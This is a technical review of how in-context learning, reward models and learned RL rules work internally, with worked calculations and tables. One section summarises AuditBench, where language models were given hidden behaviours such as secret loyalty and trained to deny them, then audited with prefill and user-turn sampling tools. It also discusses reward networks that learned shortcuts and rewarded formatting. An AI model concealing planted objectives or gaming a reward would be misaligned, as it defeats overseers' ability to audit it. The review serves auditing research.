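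In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) considered a wider set of candidate algorithms. They proved that transformers can implement gradient descent on one example at a time, and an exact solution that processes the examples one by one. They then trained standard transformers on regression prompts with eight inputs and compared their predictions with those of several textbook algorithms.

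A 16-layer network's predictions agreed closely with those of least squares, and much less with those from a single gradient step or from averaging the nearest examples. With fewer than eight examples, many sets of weights fit perfectly, and the network's predictions matched those of the smallest set, which least squares picks by convention. When the researchers added noise to the outputs, the network matched ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights. The penalty that best fit the network's predictions was the optimal one for each noise level.

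The algorithm that best matched the transformer also depended on the number of layers. One-layer networks were closest to a single gradient step, although the fit was poor. Networks with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, and networks with eight or more layers matched least squares. All of them had the same training objective, so the objective doesn't determine which algorithm a transformer learns.

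Akyürek and colleagues then trained probes to read two quantities from the network's activations: the moment vector, which is the sum of each input times its output (10 in the worked example), and the least squares solution (2 in the example). The probes could read the moment vector from about layer 7 and the solution from about layer 12, the same order as in a calculation by hand. They were significantly worse at recovering the moment vector from a control network, which was trained with the same regression weights in every prompt and so had nothing to learn from the examples.

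This is good evidence that the network computes something like a regression, but neither quantity distinguishes gradient descent from competing methods. The moment vector is the first gradient with its sign reversed, but it is also used to compute the exact solution. All successful methods reach the least squares solution. Probes for the intermediate estimates, such as 1 and 1.5, would be more informative. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, also advise care in drawing conclusions from the mere presence of information in a network.

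### The internal objective in next-token prediction

Those experiments trained networks on regression prompts, while language models learn to predict the next item in a text. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) therefore trained transformers to predict the next observation in synthetic sequences. In the simplest kind, each observation is the previous one multiplied by a hidden matrix, plus noise. Every sequence has a new random matrix, so the network can't memorise the matrix and has to estimate it from the observations.

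They claim that the network does this by reducing

L(Φ) = ½Σ‖sₖ₊₁ − Φsₖ‖²,

where sₖ is the observation at step k, the sum runs over the pairs of neighbouring observations seen so far, and Φ is a linear model that exists only in the activations. The sequence 1, 2, 4 contains the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), so the earlier calculation applies. One gradient step gives Φ = 1 and predicts 4 as the next number, while the minimum of L gives Φ = 2 and predicts 8. The researchers call L a mesa-objective, the term Hubinger and colleagues use for the objective of a search inside a trained network. The training objective scores the network's predictions over all sequences, whereas L scores a temporary model on the past of a single sequence.

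If the claim is right, an early layer must combine neighbouring observations into the same token, because a gradient step needs the input and the target together. Probes could decode the previous observation almost perfectly from the output of the first attention layer, but not observations further back. When each observation revealed only part of the system's state, probes could decode several earlier ones, as the theory predicts, because the network then needs more of the past to predict well.

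The weights provide more direct evidence. A trained single layer of linear attention matched one gradient step almost exactly, provided the step size and the starting value of Φ were also learned. In a six-layer linear network, each attention head could be described by 16 numbers instead of 3,200, with almost no loss of performance. But von Oswald and colleagues concede that the resulting formula is hard to interpret as optimisation.

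For deeper networks, they proposed an algorithm that uses most of its layers to even out the curvature and then takes one gradient step. They tuned it for the best performance, not for similarity to the transformer. Even so, with three and seven steps, it reproduced the errors across the sequence of standard transformers with three and seven attention layers, respectively. Probes for the next observation and for the rescaled inputs also became more accurate with depth, as they would if the transformers used this algorithm.

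They also replaced softmax attention with the linear attention that the constructions assume, one layer at a time, training each replacement to imitate the original. With enough input dimensions, this made little difference to the loss except in the first layer, which does the copying. They then designed a layer that minimises L plus a penalty in a single step. A two-layer network that included it outperformed standard seven-layer transformers. This shows that L is a useful objective for these tasks, but not that standard transformers minimise it internally.

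The most useful test gave the networks regression prompts, which they had never seen in training. A network that reduces L should treat every pair of neighbours as an example, including pairs that join one example's output to the next input. Given the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4) and the new input 3, it receives the sequence 1, 2, 2, 4, 3. Besides the two real examples, this contains the false pairs (2, 2) and (4, 3). Minimising L then gives Φ = 26/25 = 1.04 and a prediction of 3.12 instead of 6.

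The trained networks performed worse than a proper regression on such prompts. Their error rose and then fell with more examples, and least squares on the same neighbouring pairs produced a similar curve. Performance improved when the researchers put a specially trained separator token between examples. These results support the claimed objective because it predicts a specific mistake in a new kind of prompt.

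L is better described as an implicit objective than as a mesa-objective in Hubinger and colleagues' strict sense. The constructed layers compute updates that reduce L, but they never compute the value of L or use it to compare candidate models.

### Newton's method as a rival account

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, argue that trained transformers improve too quickly from layer to layer for gradient descent. They propose iterative Newton's method, which gradually works out how to divide by the curvature. Let S be the sum of the squared inputs, or the corresponding matrix when there are several inputs. The method improves an estimate M of 1/S by computing

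M ← 2M − MSM,

and its regression weight is M times the moment vector.

In the worked example, S is 5 and the moment vector is 10. If M starts at 0.1, Newton's method and gradient descent both begin with a weight of 1, and then they separate:

| Further steps | Gradient descent | Newton's method |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 1.875 |
| 3 | 1.875 | 1.992 |

Gradient descent halves the error at each step, while Newton's method squares the relative error. The last Newton value equals the weight after eight gradient steps, and one more Newton iteration would match sixteen.

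Fu and colleagues trained a separate readout for every layer of a transformer and compared its predictions with those of gradient descent and Newton's method. Each middle layer made about as much progress as three Newton iterations, and some layers made as much as hundreds of gradient descent steps. They also tried data whose curvature differs greatly between directions. If the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature rises from 100 to 10,000, gradient descent needs about 100 times as many steps, while Newton's method needs at most about twice as many. The transformers' rate of progress hardly changed, which fits Newton's method and is hard to reconcile with plain gradient descent.

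That evidence rules out plain gradient descent in these networks, but it doesn't establish that they run Newton's method. The paper's construction performs one Newton iteration per layer, while the measured rate was three, so the trained network must be doing something different from the construction or something in addition to it. The separate readouts also complicate the interpretation, because training a readout can improve a layer's predictions in ways that the original network never uses.

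The rival accounts are also more alike than their titles suggest. Both GD++ and the 2023 algorithm for deep networks correct for curvature. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that a variant of gradient descent can mimic Newton's method by approximating the inverse implicitly. *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners* (2024) offers an explanation for the similarity. *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* (2024) extends the approach to logistic regression, a method for classification, but its result is about what transformers can approximate, not what training produces.

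Gradient descent, GD++ and Newton's method all reduce the same squared error, so an analyst can be fairly confident about what these small networks optimise, even if unsure which algorithm they use. The algorithm still matters for predicting how a network will handle unusual prompts, where one method may fail and another may not.

### Tests that separate the algorithms

Quite different procedures can give the same prediction on a single prompt. In the worked example, ridge regression with a penalty of ½ × 5w² gives w = 10/(5 + 5) = 1, the same as one gradient step. The next table compares ridge regression with one gradient step of size 0.1, least squares, and retrieval, which averages the example outputs and gives more weight to examples whose inputs are similar to the new input. The new input is always 3.

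| Examples | One gradient step | Ridge regression | Least squares | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2), (2, 4) | 3 | 3 | 6 | Between 2 and 4 |
| (2, 4), (3, 6) | 7.8 | 4.3 | 6 | Between 4 and 6 |
| (10, 20), (20, 40) | 300 | 5.9 | 6 | Between 20 and 40 |

Changing the scale of the inputs reveals a fixed step size. Asking for a prediction outside the range of the examples reveals retrieval, because retrieval can only average outputs it has seen. Retrieval is an important rival explanation because induction heads work this way. Induction heads are pairs of attention layers that find similar earlier items and copy what followed them, and researchers have linked them to in-context learning in language models. Von Oswald and colleagues showed that retrieval gets worse on their sequences as the number of input dimensions grows, while least squares hardly changes.

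Gradient descent and Newton's method are harder to tell apart from a transformer's outputs alone, because both reach the same answer if they run for long enough. Prompts whose examples give a loss with very uneven curvature make the two easier to distinguish, as does reading the prediction after each layer.

Editing the activations would be a stronger test. In the construction, the first layer leaves remainders of 1 and 2 in the two example tokens. If we overwrite the 2 with a 3, the next gradient step should add 2.1 to the prediction instead of 1.5. The edit should have no effect on a network that had already computed the moment vector and was only refining its estimate of 1/S. We could also replace that estimate with one from another prompt, which should change the answer if the network corrects for curvature. A network running plain gradient descent has no such estimate to replace.

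### Language models trained on ordinary text

In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) object to extending these results to language models. They distinguish the claim that some transformer weights implement gradient descent from the claim that training on ordinary text produces such weights. The constructions prove the first claim. The trained regression networks show that training on regression prompts can also produce such weights, but language models learn from text that isn't arranged as examples of one family of tasks.

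Some of their arguments concern the weights. In the 2022 construction, more than 99.99% of the entries in the key and query matrices would be zero for a model the size of LLaMA-7B, and the real matrices have far fewer zeros. This argument is weaker than it looks, because storing the same numbers in a rotated coordinate system gives an equivalent network with few zeros. A better objection is that the right step size depends on the number of examples, and the construction doesn't explain how a network would adjust it.

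Language models also often change their answers when the examples in the prompt are reordered, whereas order makes no difference to ordinary gradient descent, which averages over all the examples. Shen and colleagues confirmed this sensitivity to order with LLaMA-7B on news classification, using ten orderings of eight examples. Order affected the model more when the examples were in the prompt than when it was fine-tuned on them, whether with Adam or with updates on one example at a time.

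This rules out an exact match with full-batch gradient descent, but not with every gradient-based procedure. A language model can use only earlier examples when it processes each one, so the remainders left by the first layer depend on the order. With the noisy examples (1, 2) and (2, 5), two layers of the construction predict 5.70 at input 3, and 5.64 if the examples are swapped. This effect is much smaller than a changed answer, so a gradient-based account would still have to explain the large swings.

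Shen and colleagues also compared prompting with fine-tuning on the same one to eight examples, across four classification datasets. They fine-tuned either the whole model or the value matrix of a single layer, then compared accuracy and the ten most probable next tokens. Prompting and fine-tuning gave clearly different results on every measure, and prompting usually did better. On news classification, fine-tuning reached 42% accuracy with eight examples and needed 512 to reach 69%.

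In the researchers' own control, two versions of the model fine-tuned with different learning rates or for different lengths of time usually had little overlap with each other either. Low overlap with prompting therefore doesn't rule out that prompting is gradient descent. Fine-tuning a value matrix also doesn't directly test von Oswald and colleagues' account, in which the temporary model exists in the activations. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't search all possible parts of the model and describe the equivalence as an open hypothesis.

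*Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) proposes that transformers may learn to classify by a form of gradient descent, and *Context Collapse* (2026) still presents gradient descent as one of the main theoretical accounts of in-context learning. Neither paper establishes what happens in models trained on ordinary text. *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners* calls the exact mechanism in those models a major open problem.

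Shen and colleagues suggest that a language model may not learn a task from the examples in its prompt, but may instead recognise the task and rely on what it learned in training. For example, a model given a few labelled film reviews might use them only to recognise that it should judge sentiment. Reversing all the labels helps to separate the two possibilities, because a model that fits the examples should reverse its answers, while one that only recognises the task should keep giving the usual ones. Reversed answers would show that the model uses the labels, but not whether it does so through gradient descent, retrieval or a learned rule for following reversed instructions.

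## Reward models trained on human preferences

Once a language model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further so that it gives replies people like. Nobody can write down a reward function for a good reply, so developers ask people to choose the better of two replies to the same prompt. A second network, the reward model, learns to give the chosen replies higher scores. Developers then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to write replies that score highly. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

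A meta-learned reward can contain almost anything, as long as it produces agents that do well on the meta-objective. But people know roughly what a reward model is meant to do, which is to give higher scores to replies that people prefer. They don't know whether the network learned this or something else that agrees with it on the training comparisons.

### From choices to scores

A reward model is usually a language model with a new output layer that produces a single number r(x, y) for a prompt x and a reply y. The Bradley–Terry model turns two scores into a probability. The chance that people prefer reply y₁ to reply y₂ is

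σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(d) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ).

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, give the standard training loss as the average of

−log σ(r(x, chosen reply) − r(x, rejected reply)).

Suppose someone chose a reply that the reward model scored 0.4 over one it scored 1.0. The model gave this choice a probability of σ(−0.6) = 0.35, so the loss is 1.04. Training raises the first score and lowers the second. Once each has moved by 0.5, the scores are 0.9 and 0.5, the probability is 0.60 and the loss is 0.51.

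If three-quarters of people prefer one reply to another, the loss is lowest when the gap between their scores is ln 3, or about 1.1. If everyone prefers it, a larger gap always lowers the loss, so the size of the gap depends partly on when training stops. Adding 100 to the score of every reply to one prompt changes none of the gaps for that prompt, so the comparisons can't determine whether a good answer to one question is worth more than a good answer to another.

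### Shortcuts in grid worlds and Atari games

*Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) is an early study of what reward networks learn. It argues that an agent's objective may be easier to understand than its policy. For example, a passenger being driven to the airport in an unfamiliar city can predict the destination but not the turns along the way.

The reward networks learned directly from the true reward, using an expert agent's moves, rather than from human judgements. This should have made the task easier, because human data is noisy and often biased. In the first environment, an agent moves around an 11-by-11 image and gets a reward of 1 when it covers a goal block, which lies in either the top left or the bottom right corner. The reward network receives the images before and after each move. The environment's code finds the goal in the first image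 and checks whether the agent covers it in the second.

Michaud and colleagues drew saliency maps, which show how strongly the output responds to a small change in each pixel. The network depended mainly on the second image, so it could not be doing the same calculation as the code. They guessed that it had learned to output 0 if a goal block was visible and 1 otherwise. This rule works in training because the agent hides the block on reaching it.

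The saliency map could only suggest this hypothesis, so they confirmed it by testing the network on altered images. With no goal block, the network gave a reward close to 1. With two blocks, one of them under the agent, the reward was close to 0, and with many blocks it was negative.

However, the shortcut did little harm when Michaud and colleagues trained new agents in an environment with goals in both corners. The network gave a reward of about 0 when the agent reached a goal and slightly less than 0 otherwise. These values were wrong, but reaching a goal still gave the higher reward, and the agents did almost exactly as well as agents trained on the true reward. They also describe an environment where the shortcut would be disastrous. If touching some object removed all the goals, the learned reward would lead the agent to touch that object.

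The researchers then trained reward networks on Atari games and blurred one part of the screen at a time to see how the output changed. In Breakout, the network depended mostly on the ball's position. In Seaquest, it depended on the score display, which changes at the moment the agent earns a reward. Breakout's display changes one step later, so the network could not use it. When they removed the display, the Breakout network's output stayed the same and the Seaquest network's output became very noisy.

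One would expect agents trained on the Seaquest network to suffer more from the missing display, but the published returns don't show this.

| Game | Score display | Return with the true reward | Return with the learned reward | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | Shown | 360.3 | 141.9 | 39% |
| Breakout | Removed | 258.5 | 90.1 | 35% |
| Seaquest | Shown | 1,746 | 712 | 41% |
| Seaquest | Removed | 934 | 540 | 58% |

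Without the display, the Seaquest agents did better relative to agents trained on the true reward. The comparison is rough, because removing the display also halved the return of Seaquest agents whose reward didn't depend on it. Those agents may have used the display to choose actions, or the results may vary a lot between runs.

Michaud and colleagues conclude that these tools reveal what a reward network responds to but poorly predict whether the reward will transfer to a new environment. A saliency map treats every change in output as equally important. Doubling all rewards changes every output but leaves the optimal policy the same, whereas a small change, such as swapping the rewards of the best and second-best states, can alter the policy completely. Michaud and colleagues suggest building on distances between reward functions, such as EPIC, that ignore differences that can't affect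 the optimal policy.

### Counterfactual trajectories

Michaud and colleagues altered their inputs by hand, while *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2024) generates the alterations automatically. Each explanation consists of two short trajectories that start in the same state, and their average rewards. If a car receives an average reward of 4 for driving straight and 2 for swerving, a reader can guess that the reward function penalises swerving.

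The reward function was learned from 1,000 demonstrations in a grid world where an agent rescues people from a burning building. A search algorithm chose pairs of trajectories by six criteria. It favoured pairs with a large difference in reward, similar behaviour and short trajectories. It also favoured pairs that began where the agent's choice mattered, differed from earlier pairs, and included an alternative the trained agent might plausibly follow.

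To test whether the pairs were useful, Wehner and colleagues trained a second neural network on 800 of them as a substitute for a human reader. The network received 46 hand-picked features of each trajectory, such as the average distance from an object, and learned to predict the rewards. Its predictions for unseen trajectories correlated with the real rewards at 0.60 at most. Networks trained on randomly generated pairs did much worse.

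A correlation of 0.60 accounts for only 36% of the variation in reward. A person who read a few dozen pairs might learn much less, or might notice a pattern that the 46 features leave out. Wehner and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one reward function and no human readers. Their search took about 15 seconds per pair, against 0.04 seconds for a random one. The extra time is worthwhile if the limit is how many pairs a person can read, but a network could be given the roughly 370 random pairs that can be generated in the same time.

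Potential shaping causes another problem. The trajectories in a pair start in the same place but can end in different places, so the shaping terms don't cancel. In the corridor from A to B to a goal, the shaped reward gives 4.5 for stepping to B and 0 for staying at A, so a reader would conclude that B is the goal. The algorithm's preference for short trajectories makes this mistake more likely, and its trajectories averaged under three steps.

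### Scoring every one-token reply

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A reward model's vocabulary is small enough to test completely, so in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten leading open reward models to score every possible one-token reply to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Four were built from Google's Gemma models, which have a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, and six from Meta's Llama models, which have about 128,000.

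Two reward models from the same developer gave quite different scores. The one built on Gemma scored "LOVE" highest, while the one built on Llama scored "freedom" highest. The lowest-scoring items were mostly violent words and slurs for the Gemma-based model, and mostly fragments of computer code for the Llama-based model. Both also gave very low scores to some ordinary words for minority groups. Christian and colleagues suggest that these words appear disproportionately often in the rejected replies in the training data.

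In a search over short replies, "Jews" was among the lowest-scoring answers both when the question asked for the greatest thing ever and when it asked for the worst, which fits a penalty for mentioning the group at all. A low score on the first question alone would not mean much, since most nouns are poor answers to it.

The researchers also compared the reward models with 1.8 million choices by visitors to a website that ranks things, people and concepts. The average rank correlation was 0.29, which means that a model and the visitors ordered about 65% of pairs the same way, compared with 50% by chance. Two reward models agreed on about 78% of pairs. The visitors ranked "Universe" first, while its average rank among the models was 320. Some disagreement with the visitors is expected, because they don't represent the public and they saw pictures. The disagreement between models is more concerning,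 because developers often treat them as interchangeable.

There are too many longer replies to test them all, so Christian and colleagues used an optimisation method to search for high-scoring ones. On the small Gemma-based model, "LOVE" alone scored 4.56, but the same word between pairs of asterisks, which mark bold type, scored 9.05. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this gap means that people would prefer the version with asterisks about 99 times in 100. That is hard to believe, which suggests that the model learned to reward formatting. However, reward models train mostly on full replies, so their scores for single words may be a poor guide to how they rank ordinary answers.

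### What the base model contributes

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson et al., 2026) traced the difference between "love" and "freedom" to the language models on which the reward models were built. The study used 54 versions of the question and a list of words that psychologists had sorted into agency (such as "success") and communion (such as "friends"). Reward models built on Llama ranked agency words higher than those built on Gemma did, and communion words lower. The probabilities that the original language models gave these words differed in the same way, even before the models were trained to follow instructions.

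Differences in training data could still have explained the gap between the reward models, so the researchers trained their own from both language models, using identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed early in training and then stopped narrowing. In further runs with different amounts of data, it took roughly 100,000 comparisons to mitigate the gap. Reward models built on a third language model, Qwen, still differed from those built on the other two after that much data.

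The Bradley–Terry loss helps to explain this because it constrains only the gaps between replies that people compared, or replies that the network treats as similar to them. Few people are likely to have compared "freedom" with "love", so the network can keep its initial ranking of the two without increasing the loss. Many reward functions fit the comparisons about equally well, and the network's starting point influences which one training produces.

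### Rewards as sums of readable features

A sparse autoencoder is a tool for reading a network's activations. It takes a list of activations x and computes

z = TopK(W(x − b)),

where W is a trained matrix, b is a trained list of constants, and TopK keeps the k largest numbers and sets the rest to zero. A second matrix then reconstructs x from z, and training makes the reconstruction as accurate as possible. Because z has many more entries than x but only a few are active at once, researchers hope that each entry, or feature, will correspond to one recognisable idea.

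Zhang and colleagues built a sparse autoencoder into a reward model. They trained the autoencoder on the middle layer of a Llama model, removed the later layers, and computed the reward as a weighted sum of the autoencoder's features, r = Σzᵢwᵢ. They then trained the weights and the earlier layers on human comparisons, and had GPT-4o describe each feature from texts that activated it. GPT-4o labelled two of the positively weighted features "Calculations and programming" and "Ethical considerations".

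The sum is exact, so an analyst can see how much each feature contributed to a score. The features' labels are less certain. Two of the three sample texts for the calculation feature end with a final answer in a box, so the feature may partly respond to the box rather than to the calculation. Testing the feature on boxed answers with faulty working, and on sound working without a box, would help to separate the two.

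The weights can also be misleading, because a large weight on a topic may have nothing to do with what people prefer. Suppose both replies to a maths question activate the calculation feature with strength 2, and one also activates a refusal feature with strength 1. With weights of 0.8 and −0.5, the scores are 1.6 and 1.1. Raising the calculation weight to 80 would leave the gap at 0.5, so this comparison provides no information about that weight.

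*SparseRM* (2025) selects the features that best separate preferred from rejected replies. On a test of truthfulness, four of its top ten features concerned whether statements were correct, including one for "WRONG, untrue remarks". Another responded to jokes and pranks, which might help on a test full of popular misconceptions but penalise harmless humour elsewhere.

### Inferring the reward from the tuned model

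Developers often release a language model without the reward model that shaped it. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer a reward from behaviour. RLHF normally includes a penalty for moving away from the original model, and in that case the best possible tuned model satisfies

r(x, y) = (1/β) log(π₁(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) + a constant for each prompt,

where π₀ and π₁ are the probabilities of the reply before and after tuning, and β sets how strongly the reward counts against the penalty.

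Suppose tuning raises the probability of a polite reply from 20% to 60% and lowers that of a blunt one from 80% to 40%. With β = 1, the polite reply's reward must be log 3 − log 0.5 = 1.79 higher than the blunt one's. With β = 0.5, it must be 3.58 higher. We can't tell these cases apart from behaviour alone, and the formula holds only if tuning reached the best possible model.

*IR³* (2026) avoids calculating these probabilities. It mixes one reply from the tuned model with several from the original and trains a reward network to pick out the tuned model's reply. In the example, suppose each model gives one reply and only one of the two is polite. The probability that the polite reply came from the tuned model is 0.48/(0.48 + 0.08) = 86%. The difference of 1.79 in reward gives the same figure. The paper acknowledges that several rewards can produce the same policy.

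*Insights from the Inverse* (2024) trains a reward model to judge toxicity, tunes language models with it, infers a reward from the tuned models, and compares the inferred reward with the known original. Christian and colleagues treated the difference between Gemma and Llama as a reward. Simple log ratios gave extreme scores to junk tokens that neither model would ever produce, so they also tried weighting each ratio by the token's probability. In a check similar to the toxicity test, they tuned a copy of Gemma to favour ten words about authority, and the weighted version was the best at recovering those words. Applied to Gemma and Llama, it put "Freedom" at the top and "Love" almost at the bottom.

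A change in behaviour can also reflect what was easiest to learn rather than what was rewarded most. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, used one sparse autoencoder to compare a small language model at 13 points during training on maths problems. The features that grew the most were related to formatting, such as the breaks between steps. Adding them to the original model raised the share of correct answers in the required format from 5% to 19%, about the same as training did, but had much less effect on the share of answers that were correct in any format. Longer training improved the reasoning somewhat. Someone inferring the reward from the early changes would probably have concluded that it was mostly about layout.

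### Tests with a planted answer

Plausible explanations of a reward model's behaviour are easy to find but hard to check. Christian and colleagues' explanation for the low scores of minority groups is reasonable, but developers document their training data too poorly for anyone to confirm it. If researchers deliberately train a known preference into a reward model, they can count how often a method finds it and how often the method produces a convincing but wrong explanation.

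In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) did this on a large scale with language models. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. They planted each behaviour by training a model either on conversations that demonstrated it or on 40,000 invented documents that described it. They combined each method with two ways of training the model not to admit the behaviour, which gave four models per behaviour and 56 in all.

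An investigator language model (Claude Haiku 4.5) could chat with each model and use one additional tool. It then submitted ten guesses, and the researchers counted the attempt as a success if any guess was right. They repeated this 16 times for every model and tool.

| Additional tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None (chat only) | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
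| Writing the user's next message, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Starting the model's reply for it, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| Pushing the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The technique of having a model write the user's next message comes from Marks and colleagues (2025), who had teams search for an objective planted in a language model. A model that has learned not to disclose something in its own replies may still disclose it when writing as the user. Without a helper model to supply varied prompts, the first three tools in the table did no better than chat alone.

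Sparse autoencoders provided little benefit on any type of model. The setup weakens this evidence against them, because the tool showed only features that were active on 50 general prompts, so it could have missed behaviours that appear only in particular contexts, and the investigator was a fairly small model. Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could bring up relevant evidence and still not help, because the investigator ignored it, couldn't separate it from noise, or drew no hypothesis from it. Barez and colleagues consider it unclear whether current methods for studying a network's internals are sufficient for safety.

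The tools' success depended heavily on how the researchers planted a behaviour. The best tool succeeded more than 80% of the time on models trained on documents, but gave only modest gains on models trained on demonstrations. Those gains largely disappeared when the researchers used the stronger method of training against confession. Success on one kind of planted behaviour is therefore weak evidence of success on another, and even weaker evidence of success on an objective that nobody planted. Allowing ten guesses also makes the task easier than a real audit, where someone has to decide which guess to act on.

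These tests used language models, but the same approach would suit reward models. Researchers could alter the training comparisons so that the longer reply wins whenever the prompt contains a spelling mistake, then give the trained reward model to analysts who don't know the rule. Scoring one-token replies would not reveal the rule, because those replies all have the same length. Testing altered inputs would reveal it quickly, but only if an analyst thought to misspell the prompt.

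## Whether the analysis carries over to new environments and other agents

A method that finds one kind of planted behaviour may miss another. Similarly, an account of an update rule can be correct in one setting and wrong in the next. The rule's weights stay the same, but its behaviour depends on its inputs, which change with the environment, the agent's progress and any other agents learning at the same time.

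### Training environments and time remaining

The environments in the outer loop affect which rule the search finds. *Discovering General Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Adversarial Environment Design* (2023) studies this effect for rules like Learned Policy Gradient (LPG). Its method, GROOVE, selects training environments using an estimate of regret, which is how far the rule's agents fall short of what they could have achieved.

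Favouring high-regret environments during training changes the meta-objective. Suppose one rule scores 1 on nine tasks and 0 on a tenth, while another scores 0.85 on all ten. If every task counts equally, the first rule wins by 0.90 to 0.85. If half of the training is on the tenth task, the first rule averages 0.5 and the second wins. Probe results from the original LPG may therefore not apply to a rule trained with GROOVE, even if the two share an architecture. The search method also matters, and *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* notes that evolution often finds better rules than meta-gradients do.

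A rule can also behave differently at different stages of an agent's training. *Discovering Temporally-Aware Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* describes a version of LPG that is given the length of the agent's training. Agents with long training runs typically had lower returns at a given step than agents with short ones, but they kept improving and finished higher. An analyst who saw only the early part of a long run might conclude that the rule was bad at raising return, or that it rewarded exploration for its own sake. The ordinary LPG did not match this version even with a hand-designed learning rate schedule.

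The learned optimiser OPEN also takes the stage of training into account. Goldie, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Can Learned Optimization Make Reinforcement Learning Less Difficult?*, designed it to address three problems. The training data change as the agent improves, networks gradually lose the ability to learn new things, and agents can settle too early on a poor policy. For each parameter, OPEN receives the parameter's value, its gradient and six running averages of past gradients. It also receives four other signals:

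- how far training has progressed
- how long the agent has been training on the current batch of data
- how inactive the neuron that the parameter feeds into has become
- how deep in the network the parameter lies

OPEN makes its updates slightly random to encourage exploration. Unlike LPG and DiscoRL, it uses PPO's hand-written loss, so it changes only how the agent descends the loss. Goldie and colleagues report that OPEN matched or beat standard optimisers after meta-training on one or a few environments, and that it generalised well to other environments and agent architectures.

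### Separating an agent's progress from its partner's

In single-agent tasks, the environment's rules don't change in response to the agent's learning. Luo and Li tested Disco103, the released DiscoRL rule, in tasks where other agents were learning too. They compared it with MAPPO, a version of PPO for teams, and with OPEN, which replaced the standard optimiser Adam in the same PPO set-up. The five "laws" in their new preprint are based on a few tasks, usually with 12 training runs per condition.

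The experiments follow a focal agent, which learns with the rule under study, and a partner. In coupled training, the partner learns from its shared experience with the focal agent, so each influences what the other learns. In decoupled training, the partner makes the same number of updates but learns from a separate copy of the environment, where the focal agent can't influence it. The two conditions may also produce partners of different skill, and Luo and Li acknowledge that their comparison includes this effect.

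To find out who improved, they saved both policies before and after training and tested all four combinations. Let J₁₀ be the return of the new focal agent with the old partner, J₀₁ the return of the old focal agent with the new partner, and so on. The team's gain is then

J₁₁ − J₀₀ = (J₁₀ − J₀₀) + (J₀₁ − J₀₀) + (J₁₁ − J₁₀ − J₀₁ + J₀₀).

The first term is the focal agent's gain with its old partner, and the second is the partner's gain with the old focal agent. The last term is the new pair's gain beyond the sum of those two.

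In a navigation task where each agent has to reach its own goal, the Disco103 team's return rose by 1.066, but the trained focal agent scored 0.119 less with the old partner than it had before training. The other two terms must therefore add up to 1.066 + 0.119 = 1.185, which is more than the whole improvement. Using the team's learning curve to measure the focal agent's progress would give the wrong direction of change.

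The first term can be negative even when the focal agent has learned something useful. Suppose two drivers start on the left side of the road, with a return of 1. Training moves both to the right, where the surface is better and the return is 1.2. If they drive on different sides, the return is 0. The first two terms are therefore −1 each, and the last is 2.2. What the focal driver has learned is useful, but only with a partner that has learned the same thing.

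Luo and Li therefore also tested each focal agent with a bank of ten unfamiliar partners. In navigation, Disco103's agent scored 0.036 less with these partners after training than before, a change that could be due to chance. MAPPO's team gained 1.870 in the same setting, and the paper's supplementary comparisons imply that MAPPO's focal agent gained about 1.01 with the unfamiliar partners. So agents can learn a transferable skill from this task, but Disco103's agent had not yet done so.

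In another set of runs, Disco103's gain with the bank was 0.98 below MAPPO's after about 131,000 steps but 0.13 above it after about 1.05 million. But Disco103's agents completed the task with unfamiliar partners in only 46% of episodes, compared with 95% for MAPPO. Completion requires both agents to be at their goals at the same time. Luo and Li suggest that the Disco103 pairs settled for compromises that brought them closer to their goals without both arriving. If so, an analyst could correctly conclude that Disco103 raises return but wrongly predict that its agents would complete the task more often.

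### Unfamiliar partners in Overcooked

In Overcooked, two cooks share a small kitchen and earn reward by delivering soup. After coupled training, MAPPO's team had a return of 18.49 and Disco103's had 2.81. With the bank of unfamiliar partners, MAPPO's return was 2.99 and Disco103's was 9.96. Luo and Li conclude that MAPPO locks agents into rigid conventions, while Disco103, the discovered rule, keeps them flexible. They point out that MAPPO's agents and their unfamiliar partners spent 28% of the time colliding or blocking each other, compared with 13% for Disco103. Both figures were about 10% before training.

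The bank consists of four partners trained by reinforcement learning, four trained to imitate demonstrations, and two scripted partners that follow a fixed, competent cooking routine. The published changes for each type of partner make it possible to work out the following average returns:

| Partners | Disco103, before training | Disco103, after | MAPPO, before training | MAPPO, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
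| All ten | 13.34 | 9.96 | 12.80 | 2.99 |
| The two scripted partners | 64.0 | 47.2 | 63.5 | 11.5 |
| The other eight | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.14 | 0.87 |

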